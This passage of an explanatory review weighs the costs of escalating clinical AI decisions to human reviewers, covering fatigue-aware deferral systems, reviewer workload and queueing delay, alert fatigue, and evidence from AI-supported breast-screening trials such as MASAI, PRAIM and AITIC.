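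Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide enough that the benefit could be very small, and the trial tested the two cues together, so either might account for most of the benefit. The traffic light shows the clinician where to look, based on three AI models' reviews of ChatGPT's answer. If all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the clinician sees a green light on a wrong answer and may trust it more than they would have without the light. Explaining the AI's reasoning is less promising, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

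A more drastic option is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong. The clinician then decides the case unaided, as Jia and colleagues proposed for cases outside what the software can handle. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on records from emergency departments in Nashville and Boston. One AI model predicted which patients would die or need intensive care, and which would return within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, predicted when the first was likely to be wrong or very uncertain, and the system withheld the first model's predictions in those cases.

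The clinicians in this test were partly simulated. Their original decisions came from the records, and fixed rules determined whether they changed those decisions. They could change a decision only if the AI rated the patient as sicker than they had. Brown and colleagues based this rule on evidence that, for legal reasons, clinicians are reluctant to dismiss a warning, the same pressure as in the thyroid example. When the AI did rate a patient as sicker, the simulated clinicians always accepted its prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint. For everyone else, they accepted it 20% of the time.

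When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians who used it with some predictions hidden did better than clinicians alone, and their decisions were at least as fair across groups of patients. When the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, clinicians alone were fairer than the combination or about as fair. The first result compares hiding some predictions with having no AI, so it does not by itself show that hiding some predictions is better than showing them all.

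The auditor also learned from the AI's performance on its own training data, where errors may be unusually rare. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor built this way may work less well on new patients. If real clinicians learn that the system hides doubtful predictions, they may check the remaining ones even less, which would make the errors the auditor misses more likely to reach patients.

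## Workload, fatigue and waiting time

A higher escalation rate gives each clinician more cases to review. In the worked example, reviewers caught 80% of the AI's errors regardless of how many cases the clinic escalated. If a heavier load makes reviewers less careful, each extra case also lowers the share of errors they catch in the others.

Suppose the reviewers catch 80% of errors until the clinic escalates 30% of its 10,000 cases, and that their detection rate then falls by 5 percentage points with each further 1,000 cases. (These figures are invented too.)

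| Escalation rate | Detection rate | Total harmful errors | Total if detection stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 102 | 102 |
| 30% | 80% | 87 | 87 |
| 40% | 75% | 89 | 80 |
| 50% | 70% | 96 | 77 |
| 70% | 60% | 118 | 79 |
| 100% | 45% | 160 | 90 |

The best escalation rate falls from 50% to 30%. The fourth group of 1,000 cases contains 15 AI errors, and reviewers catch about 11 of them but introduce 5 new ones. Reviewing this group would therefore remove about 6 errors overall, but the extra work also makes reviewers miss 8 more of the 160 AI errors in the first 3,000 cases.

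### FALCON: escalation that allows for fatigue

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a learning-to-defer system that uses the reviewer's workload to decide which cases to escalate. It allows for changes in the reviewer's accuracy.

FALCON works through a session of 100 or 200 images one at a time, assigning each to either the person or the AI. Its decision depends on the image and on how many images the person has already judged in that session.

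The person is a simulation, whose accuracy depends only on n, the number of images judged so far. Accuracy first improves as the person warms up, until n reaches n_peak:

accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n_peak)²

After that, it declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

Here k sets how sharply accuracy declines, and n_mid is the point halfway through the decline. In a 100-image session with one of the paper's example settings, the person starts at 90% accuracy and reaches about 100% after 5 images. Accuracy then drops to 85% after about 38 images and 71% after 75. Accuracy resets at the start of the next session, as if the person had slept.

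The software learns its rule by trial and error over many simulated sessions, gaining a point for each correct final answer. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues also set lower and upper limits on the share of images that go to the person. If the rule escalates too many images, a penalty for escalating grows until the share falls back within the limits. If it escalates too few, a penalty for not escalating grows instead. Limits of 55% and 65%, for example, produce a coverage of about 40%. Each escalation affects the person's later accuracy, so the best rule may withhold an image now to save their attention for a harder one.

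The comparison was with four earlier methods. They were Mozannar and Sontag's, the 2018 method of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, and two newer ones that estimate an unfamiliar expert's skill from a sample of their answers. These are the average accuracies over all coverage levels from 0% to 100%:

| Images | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Cifar100) | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K) | 63.3% | 64.4% |
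| Microscope images of bone from mice (MiceBone) | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Slides of human colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 83.2% | 84.1% |

FALCON did better than the other methods at every coverage level on all four sets. On the bone and colon images, its lead was greatest at high coverage, when the person judged few images. Madras and colleagues' method did fairly well at high coverage but fell behind when the person judged most of the images.

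FALCON's advantage also grew with fatigue. On the everyday objects, with each method trained for the given fatigue pattern, it beat the best alternative by 0.8 percentage points when the person barely tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. Dividing the images between the person and the AI gave no improvement over the better of the two alone when the person stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, but intermediate coverage beat both when the person tired. Fatigue can therefore create a turning point in a trade-off curve that would otherwise have none.

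Only the colon slides are clinical, and no pathologist took part in the sessions. The simulated person is also as likely to be right about a hard image as an easy one, which is unrealistic. For a test closer to practice, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues applied a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading to the colon slides. In that study, correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best in this test, which still used a simulated person.

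### Tracking a reviewer's recent accuracy

A fixed curve of accuracy over time will be wrong for a reviewer who recovers after lunch or gets worse for ten minutes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) proposed a system that learns how accuracy usually changes over time, without assuming a particular curve. The system can also use feedback on whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. It gets that feedback only for escalated cases, so if it rarely escalates, it may not detect that the reviewer has recovered.

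The medical test used a simulated radiologist and chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The new method raised the average ranking score across 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.837, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With a second fatigue pattern, from an emergency department, the score rose from 0.774 to 0.807.

However, these gains depend on exaggerated fatigue. Mou and colleagues took the timing of the ups and downs in performance from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, then scaled them to the range of accuracy that individual radiologists had shown on similar X-rays, 69.5% to 88.5%. These changes were too small to affect which cases the system should escalate, so they amplified them until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of real radiologists' performance.

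Fatigue is a reason to reassign a case to the AI only if it makes the reviewer worse than the AI. If a radiologist's accuracy on some kind of X-ray drops from 88% to 80% and the AI's is 75%, the radiologist should still get the case. More patients will be harmed late in the day, but a system that tracks fatigue can't prevent this by giving those cases to the AI.

Mou and colleagues also replayed the real answers of three online workers who had labelled everyday photographs. Accuracy improved by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could be due to chance. The three were among only 18 workers, out of 2,571, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points during the task, so such a system would have much less to correct for most people.

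### Errors on long and busy shifts

In the largest study of mammogram reading in practice, the share of cancers that specialists found did not measurably change as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), analysed the work of 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England.

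The specialists also raised fewer false alarms as they worked through a list. The share of women they recalled for tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average time they spent on each woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In half of the trial, two specialists read the same list in opposite orders, and both showed this pattern, so easier cases at the end of the list cannot explain it.

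Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which cancers detected fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. They suggest that readers in both countries became less willing to recall women as they read more cases. The models above cannot show this because they give the person a single accuracy figure, which cannot separate a fall in false alarms from a slight rise in missed cancers.

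The English specialists chose their own pace and breaks, which a reviewer with a growing queue may not be able to do. Studies of busier settings find more errors. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, counted known errors in brain and spine scans at a US hospital. Radiologists made 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts with 19 scans or fewer, 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28, and 2.60 on shifts with 29 or more. On shifts with 67 to 90 scans, the rate was 3.03, 2.3 times the rate on the lightest shifts. If the share of AI errors that reviewers miss rose in the same proportion, from 20% to 45%, their detection rate would fall to 55%, the same as in the invented example at 80% escalation.

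The analysis covered one hospital, which found only a fraction of its errors, and did not adjust for differences between quiet and busy shifts. Trainees may be more sensitive to volume. In a study reported by Radiology Business, their odds of missing something were nearly three times as high on high-volume shifts.

The evidence on long shifts comes mainly from a US company whose radiologists read scans remotely. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* analysed 2.9 million examinations, of which 0.15% had a major error, and found that errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts, but a shift with more examinations has more chances to contain an error. If every examination had the same risk, shifts with an error would average about 121 examinations, so this comparison is no evidence that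 volume makes radiologists less accurate.

Findings on night work are inconsistent. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review, cites major error rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for common scans, and 0.15% and 0.23% for more complex ones. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior radiologists corrected juniors' emergency reports no more often at night than by day. The juniors read about 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 by day, and hospital rules gave them 24 hours of rest before a night shift. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* found no significant difference in accuracy between shifts, although workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next.

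This evidence supports the general idea that very long or busy shifts cause errors, but not the steep drops in accuracy in the models. FALCON's simulated pathologists fall from at least 90% accuracy to roughly 60–70% if they read most of a session of 100 slides. The English mammogram readers handled twice as many cases with no measurable loss of detection. The decline may be real for some tasks and people, but a hospital would have to measure it in its own reviewers before building it into an escalation rule.

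### Alerts that clinicians override

Clinicians may also stop paying attention because too many of the warnings they see are useless. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites figures showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the alerts in prescribing and record systems. The paper's own study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically accepted about a fifth of reminders about recommended care and fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

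Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If that held for three more reminders, acceptance would fall by about two-thirds. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. It was not associated with the number of patients or visits. The study compared clinicians with one another, so those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override.

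An override is not necessarily a mistake, because the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may have a good reason to ignore it (*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*). The evidence on monitors that patients wear in hospital is more worrying. In the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts found mostly negative effects. Several linked frequent false alarms to slower responses or none at all, and some nurses switched the alarms off.

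As a clinic escalates more cases, a smaller share of those cases contains errors, so escalations can become like these alerts. In the worked example, 9% of the first 1,000 cases escalated contain errors, compared with 2% when the clinic escalates all 10,000.

### How waiting time grows

Reviewers who never tire can still fall behind. The simplest model has one reviewer and one queue, with cases arriving at random and taking varying amounts of time. If capacity is the number of cases the reviewer can clear per hour, then:

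mean time to completion = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals per hour)

This follows from a more general formula that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use to study AI in the workplace. The time covers both the wait and the review itself. Suppose a clinic's AI handles 20 cases an hour and its only reviewer can clear 10:

| Escalation rate | Cases escalated per hour | Mean time to completion | Delay that one more case adds across all patients |
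|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 40% | 8 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 45% | 9 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 47.5% | 9.5 | 2 hours | 40 hours |

At 50%, cases arrive as fast as the reviewer can clear them, and the queue grows without limit. The reviewer needs some spare capacity, because ten idle minutes in the morning can't be used to review cases that arrive in an afternoon rush.

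The last column is capacity ÷ (capacity − arrivals)². It includes the new patient's own wait and the delay they cause everyone behind them. At 9 cases an hour, one more case waits about an hour but adds 10 hours of delay in total. A clinic that counts only the new patient's wait will escalate too many cases.

Waits are longer when review times vary a lot from case to case. At 9 cases an hour, the average wait before review begins is 54 minutes, but it would be 27 minutes if every case took exactly six minutes. Review times probably vary more for escalated cases than for ordinary ones, since escalated cases include the hardest to settle.

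A long queue also tempts reviewers to hurry. If a reviewer spends five minutes per case instead of six, capacity rises from 10 to 12 cases an hour, and with 9 arrivals an hour the mean time to completion falls from an hour to 20 minutes. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the best response to a long queue is to let more of the AI's low-risk answers through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. Errors that get through can then create extra work and lengthen the queue again. This result is mathematical and doesn't come from observing reviewers, but it suggests that delay and missed errors will often rise together.

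### When delay harms patients

The harm from an hour's wait can range from none to disastrous, depending on the patient. In a stroke caused by a clot, brain tissue dies while the artery stays blocked. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can progress to organ failure within hours. If treatment has to wait for a clinician to confirm the AI's answer, the delay can cause serious harm. A hospital can avoid some of that harm by letting staff begin urgent treatment during the review.

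Delay hardly matters for a slow disease, provided the patient gets the result and returns for treatment. A patient with early diabetic retinopathy loses little if a specialist reads the photographs the next day. A repeat prescription can also wait, unless the patient is about to run out of the medicine.

In the worked example, review prevents a net 0.067 errors per case among the 1,000 least certain cases. Suppose an hour's delay does 1% as much harm as an error. When 5 cases an hour are escalated, one more adds delay as harmful as 0.004 errors, so it is well worth reviewing. At 9 an hour, one more adds delay as harmful as 0.1 errors, so even these cases are not worth adding to the queue. If an hour's delay did only one hundred-thousandth as much harm as an error, the added delay would be as harmful as just 0.0004 errors, even at 9.5 cases an hour.

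### When more escalation raises total harm

Escalating one more case adds to the reviewer's fatigue, which can make them miss errors in other cases, and delays care for this patient and everyone behind them in the queue. The reviewer may also change a correct decision to a wrong one. Escalating more cases is most likely to increase total harm when reviewers are close to capacity, patients are deteriorating by the hour, and the additional cases contain few AI errors. It may never increase total harm in a clinic that has spare reviewers and treats a slow disease, unless the reviewers change many correct decisions to wrong ones.

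Hiring more staff is the most direct remedy. If a second reviewer joins the one who gets 9.5 cases an hour, and they share a list, the mean time to completion falls from two hours to about eight minutes. If two reviewers have separate lists of 9 cases an hour each, the mean time to completion is an hour, but with one shared list of 18 it is about 32 minutes. *SARC* (2026), which proposes rules for governing AI agents, concludes from the same kind of calculation that an organisation cannot choose its escalation rule separately from its staffing.

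Reviewers can work through non-urgent cases in batches. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend long, uninterrupted sessions with breaks that readers choose themselves, because accuracy improved during a session and breaks partly undid the improvement. Batches of escalated cases may work less well than batches of ordinary mammograms. According to *Radiologist burnout*, reading many normal scans helps radiologists remember what normal looks like, and they would lose that practice if the AI took all the clearly normal ones.

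A priority queue shortens the wait for urgent patients without adding staff. Suppose one of the 9 cases an hour is urgent and the reviewer always takes it next. The mean time to completion is then 12 minutes for urgent cases and 66 minutes for the rest, compared with an hour for everyone in a single queue. The total delay is unchanged, but more of it falls on patients who can wait more safely. However, the software could label an urgent case as routine and send it to the back of the queue.

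A clinic can also limit how many cases each reviewer gets. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend 19 to 26 brain and spine scans per shift, and cite national guidelines of up to 6 CT or MRI scans an hour in the UK and 4 in Japan. *From Sentiment to Signal* suggests agreeing with staff on the number of alerts before training the software. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If staff will accept two alerts a day, the software can flag at most 1.7% of scores.

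A limit prevents overload, but the clinic still has to decide what happens to the cases above it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a cap on total review time for institutions that check AI output, notes that delays grow without limit if the backlog does. Refusing every case above the limit, one of the options in *SARC*, could deny patients treatment they need. The clinic could instead raise its threshold for escalation as the queue grows, leaving the least doubtful cases to the AI. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies such a rule for content moderation, in which the penalty for escalating a case depends on the current delay, but it assumes that human reviewers are always right.

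Better filtering of alerts before clinicians see them reduces their workload, but a filter can also remove an alert about a real emergency. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes that stronger AI models check doubtful cases first, so that clinicians see fewer false alarms. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, clinicians monitoring 445 patients with implanted heart recorders had 4,261 alerts to review before an AI filter was introduced and 2,509 afterwards. The filter removed 1,007 alerts, which explains only part of the drop of 1,752.

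## Sharing medical images between AI and clinicians

Medical imaging provides some of the most direct measurements of what happens when AI takes over part of a clinician's work. Hospitals keep the images, so researchers can try different ways of dividing them between AI and clinicians, and later tests often show whether a patient had the disease. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening.

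### Two thresholds for mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an arrangement in which AI decides the mammograms it is sure about. Vara, the company that now has European certification for software of this kind, paid for the study and employed several of its authors. The AI gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks, and two thresholds divide the scores:

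- Below the lower threshold, the software reports the mammogram as normal.
- Between the thresholds, a radiologist decides without any help from the AI.
- Above the upper threshold, a radiologist reads the mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion. If the radiologist calls it normal, a warning appears, which the team calls a safety net.

The team simulated this arrangement using old mammograms and the decisions German radiologists had made about them. They assumed radiologists would accept every all-clear and every warning. The table gives the results for 82,851 mammograms from two sites that had supplied no training data. Each cell shows sensitivity, then specificity.

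| Share cleared as normal by the AI | Upper threshold 99% | Upper threshold 98% | Upper threshold 97% | Upper threshold 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.5% | 89.6%, 94.0% | 91.0%, 93.3% | 91.8%, 92.6% | 93.3%, 91.0% |
| 53.1% | 89.3%, 94.4% | 90.7%, 93.7% | 91.5%, 93.0% | 93.0%, 91.4% |
| 63.0% | 88.4%, 95.0% | 89.8%, 94.3% | 90.6%, 93.7% | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| 73.8% | 86.8%, 95.9% | 88.3%, 95.2% | 89.0%, 94.5% | 90.6%, 92.9% |

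An upper threshold of 99% means that 99% of normal mammograms in an earlier sample scored below it, so warnings become more common from left to right. A radiologist working alone had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. The AI alone was worse on both, at 84.6% and 91.3%.

Leibig and colleagues took the setting with 63.0% cleared and an upper threshold of 98% as their main example. If 60 of every 10,000 women have a cancer that screening can find, which is close to the German rate, the results come to:

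| Who decides | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 9.2 | 865 |
| AI clears 63%, a radiologist reads the rest with the safety net | 6.1 | 567 |
| One radiologist reads everything without AI | 7.7 | 656 |

Both kinds of error are lowest in the middle, as in the curve that falls and then rises. The extra cancers are found through the AI's warnings, which a clinic could also use while radiologists read every mammogram. Clearing a mammogram can never reveal a cancer, and in every column of the larger table, sensitivity falls as the AI clears more. Clearing does reduce false alarms, because radiologists no longer get the chance to flag healthy women whose mammograms the AI rates as clearly normal.

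With the upper threshold at 98%, raising the share of mammograms cleared from 44.5% to 73.8% leads to 1.6 more missed cancers per 10,000 women and about 190 fewer false alarms. A false alarm at this stage does fairly little harm, because it only sends the mammogram to a meeting where radiologists decide whether to call the woman back. A programme could therefore reasonably prefer to clear fewer mammograms.

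When Vara's software went into use in Germany, radiologists accepted fewer than half of its warnings, so the assumption that they accept every warning was too optimistic.

### CoDoC

Leibig and colleagues chose thresholds to reach a target accuracy. CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learns where the AI is more reliable than the clinicians. Like other learning-to-defer systems, it learns this from past cases that clinicians also decided. It then refers new cases to clinicians when the AI's scores fall in the range where clinicians did better. Because it works from these scores, it can be added to an existing AI without access to the images.

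On mammograms from the UK, CoDoC had 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, missed no more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Two readers with arbitration are a harder standard to beat than the single radiologist in the German simulation, although both studies used old records. CoDoC also reduced false positives in tuberculosis triage, but only with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

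Jia and colleagues object that CoDoC relies on the AI whenever the AI is confident, even though some decisions are serious enough to need a person. They prefer the German arrangement, in which the only decision the AI can make alone is to clear a patient, but they criticise both for ignoring the patient's history and symptoms. For example, a woman who has found a lump might need a human to read her mammogram even if the software rates it as clearly normal.

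### Who reads the mammograms in each trial

Screening programmes have since tested AI on women who were waiting for a result. The role of humans differed greatly between these studies. MASAI was a randomised trial in Sweden, PRAIM followed the introduction of Vara's software in Germany, and AITIC was a trial in Córdoba, Spain.

| Study | Mammograms the AI rates as low risk | Other mammograms | Share that at least one radiologist reads |
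|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist with AI support | Two radiologists with AI support | 100% |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, at least one with AI support | The same | 100% |
| AITIC, AI strategy | Nobody | Two radiologists with AI support | 36% |

The AITIC strategy is the only one of the three with an escalation rate below 100%.

### MASAI and cancers between screening rounds

In the standard group of the MASAI trial, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, and the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*). About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, which reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance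 in breast screening*.

An interim analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. The more important result came in January 2026 and concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. They show what screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive than cancers that screening finds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these figures for almost 106,000 women:

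| | AI support, one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Newsmax's *AI-Assisted Mammograms Detect More Breast Cancers* (2026) presented the first row as a 12% reduction in cancers. The reduction could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and narrowly showed it.

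The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer. Finding more harmless cancers can raise a screening program's sensitivity, since every cancer found counts as a success. That is probably not the main explanation here, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for cancers still confined to where they began.

MASAI removed one of the two readers for most women and gave the remaining readers AI support. It shows that this combination is about as safe as two unaided radiologists, or safer, but it cannot separate the effects of the two changes. It also provides no evidence about mammograms that no radiologist reads. Jessie Gommers, who led the analysis, told reporters that the study does not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist read every examination.

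The same limit applies to most trials in which AI replaces the second reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that a British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing the same replacement.

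### What radiologists found after an AI all-clear

The PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's software with women for whom neither did. The software labelled clearly normal mammograms as such in the radiologist's list, and it had a safety net like the one in the earlier simulation.

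Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With it, they called back slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3.

These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for mammograms labelled normal, then switched to another program for the rest, which left fewer cancers in the AI group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%. The team got similar results with several other ways of correcting the problem, but a randomised trial would have avoided it.

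The safety net shows the benefit more directly. It issued 2,233 warnings after a radiologist had called a mammogram normal. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the other radiologist reading the mammogram may have caught some of them.

The most useful figures for a programme considering letting AI clear mammograms alone come from the mammograms that the AI labelled normal and radiologists read anyway. The AI group had 154,891 of these. Radiologists called back 1,905 of the women, and 20 had cancer. So radiologists found 1.2% of the group's cancers through this check, and about 94 women without cancer had further tests for each cancer found.

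Reading each of these mammograms twice means about 15,500 readings per cancer found. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal, so this comes to roughly 170 hours of work for each cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these mammograms. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls 15.0% lower. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer mammograms. Most of the benefit of the warnings would have remained, with fewer false alarms and very little loss of detection.

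However, 20 may be too low a count of the cancers that the AI cleared, because many of the radiologists could see the label "normal". In the comparison group, where neither radiologist saw it, they found 25 cancers among fewer cleared mammograms. The Spanish studies show a similar pattern:

| Study and group | Did radiologists have AI support? | Mammograms the AI rated as low risk | Cancers radiologists found among them | Cancers per 10,000 |
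|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, AI group | Yes, at least one of the two | 154,891 | 20 | 1.3 |
| PRAIM, comparison group | No | 107,164 | 25 | 2.3 |
| Earlier Córdoba study | Yes | 7,917 | 1 | 1.3 |
| AITIC, standard reading | No | 19,917 | 11 | 5.5 |

(The third row comes from *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*.)

The numbers are small, and the German and Spanish programmes used different software and thresholds. But radiologists who know that the AI rates a mammogram as low risk may look less carefully, so a programme that relies on their readings to estimate how many cancers its AI misses could underestimate the number. It would be more reliable to have radiologists read a sample of cleared mammograms without seeing the AI's rating.

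### AITIC: clearing mammograms without a radiologist

AITIC is the closest test so far of leaving mammograms to AI alone. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and cleared those scoring 1 to 7. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

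| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women called back | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers. It also led to 14.8% more recalls, so it failed the trial's recall test, which allowed an increase of at most 5%. That is about 220 more women called back for 30 more cancers found.

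Those extra recalls must all have come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support, because the AI strategy cleared low-scoring examinations without recalling anyone. As in the German simulation, one part of the strategy found more cancers while another saved work, and the totals don't show the harm from the part that saved work.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed. The AI had cleared the examinations for 11 of those 24 cancers, and the other 13 examinations had gone to two radiologists with AI support.

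Clearing therefore lost at most 11 known cancers and saved 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 readings per lost cancer. That is more cancers lost per reading saved than in PRAIM, where the human check took about 15,500 readings to find one cancer. If radiologists had used AI support on every examination, they might have found up to 239 cancers instead of 228.

Nine of the 11 known cancers that the AI cleared were in women who had tomosynthesis, a scan that builds up a picture of the breast in thin layers. Based on the reported workload figures, the AI cleared about 9,100 tomosynthesis scans and 10,800 ordinary mammograms. It therefore cleared about 10 known cancers per 10,000 tomosynthesis scans and about 2 per 10,000 ordinary mammograms, although the cutoff of 7 was the same for both. With tomosynthesis, the AI strategy also brought no clear gain in detection to offset the higher risk.

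In AITIC, radiologists also read every woman's images in the standard way, so no woman relied on the AI alone for a normal result. This protected the participants, but it means the trial cannot show how many interval cancers would have occurred under the AI strategy alone.

### Cancers that nobody found at the time

Apart from MASAI, the screening studies above mostly evaluate AI on cancers that screening itself found. If the AI clears a mammogram and both radiologists also miss the cancer, the error is not counted. German screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Leibig and colleagues left out the remaining 30%, so two radiologists together had a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the AI could not improve its measured sensitivity by finding cancers that both had missed.

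Longer follow-up changes the figures considerably. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, with records of cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months. By this stricter standard, the first radiologist's sensitivity was 43.7% and the AI's was 54.1%. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. Its specificity was slightly lower than the radiologist's, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

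Some tumours that doctors find three years later were too small to see on the mammogram or did not exist yet, so a sensitivity of 43.7% does not mean that radiologists overlooked more than half of the visible cancers. Studies with a short follow-up fail to count some missed cancers, but extending it adds some that no reader could have found. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* compared six studies of AI accuracy. Two counted only cancers found at screening and the other four followed women for 12 or 24 months, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

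Even with good follow-up, cancer is so rare in screening that small changes in safety are hard to detect. The two groups in MASAI had only about 82 and 93 interval cancers. If leaving low-risk mammograms unread increased interval cancers by 10%, from 1.76 to 1.94 per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 940,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Until someone runs a trial that large, a programme that uses AI alone will have to rely partly on checking its own interval cancers year after year.

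Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily reduce harm. In PRAIM, 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. AITIC's AI strategy found 35% more in-situ cancers but only 10% more invasive ones. Detection rates don't distinguish in-situ cancers that would have become dangerous from those that would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may prevent a death, but women who have surgery for the second kind are worse off.

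*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published up to 2025, concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to let AI replace the radiologist. MASAI's interval cancer results and the AITIC results were published too late to be included. They strengthen, but do not settle, the case for letting AI alone clear some mammograms, particularly ordinary ones with very low scores.

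A programme would also have to set its own threshold. When Google's system ran on live cases at 12 British sites, without affecting care, the team had to recalibrate it because the images differed too much from the earlier ones.

### Automatic reports for normal chest X-rays

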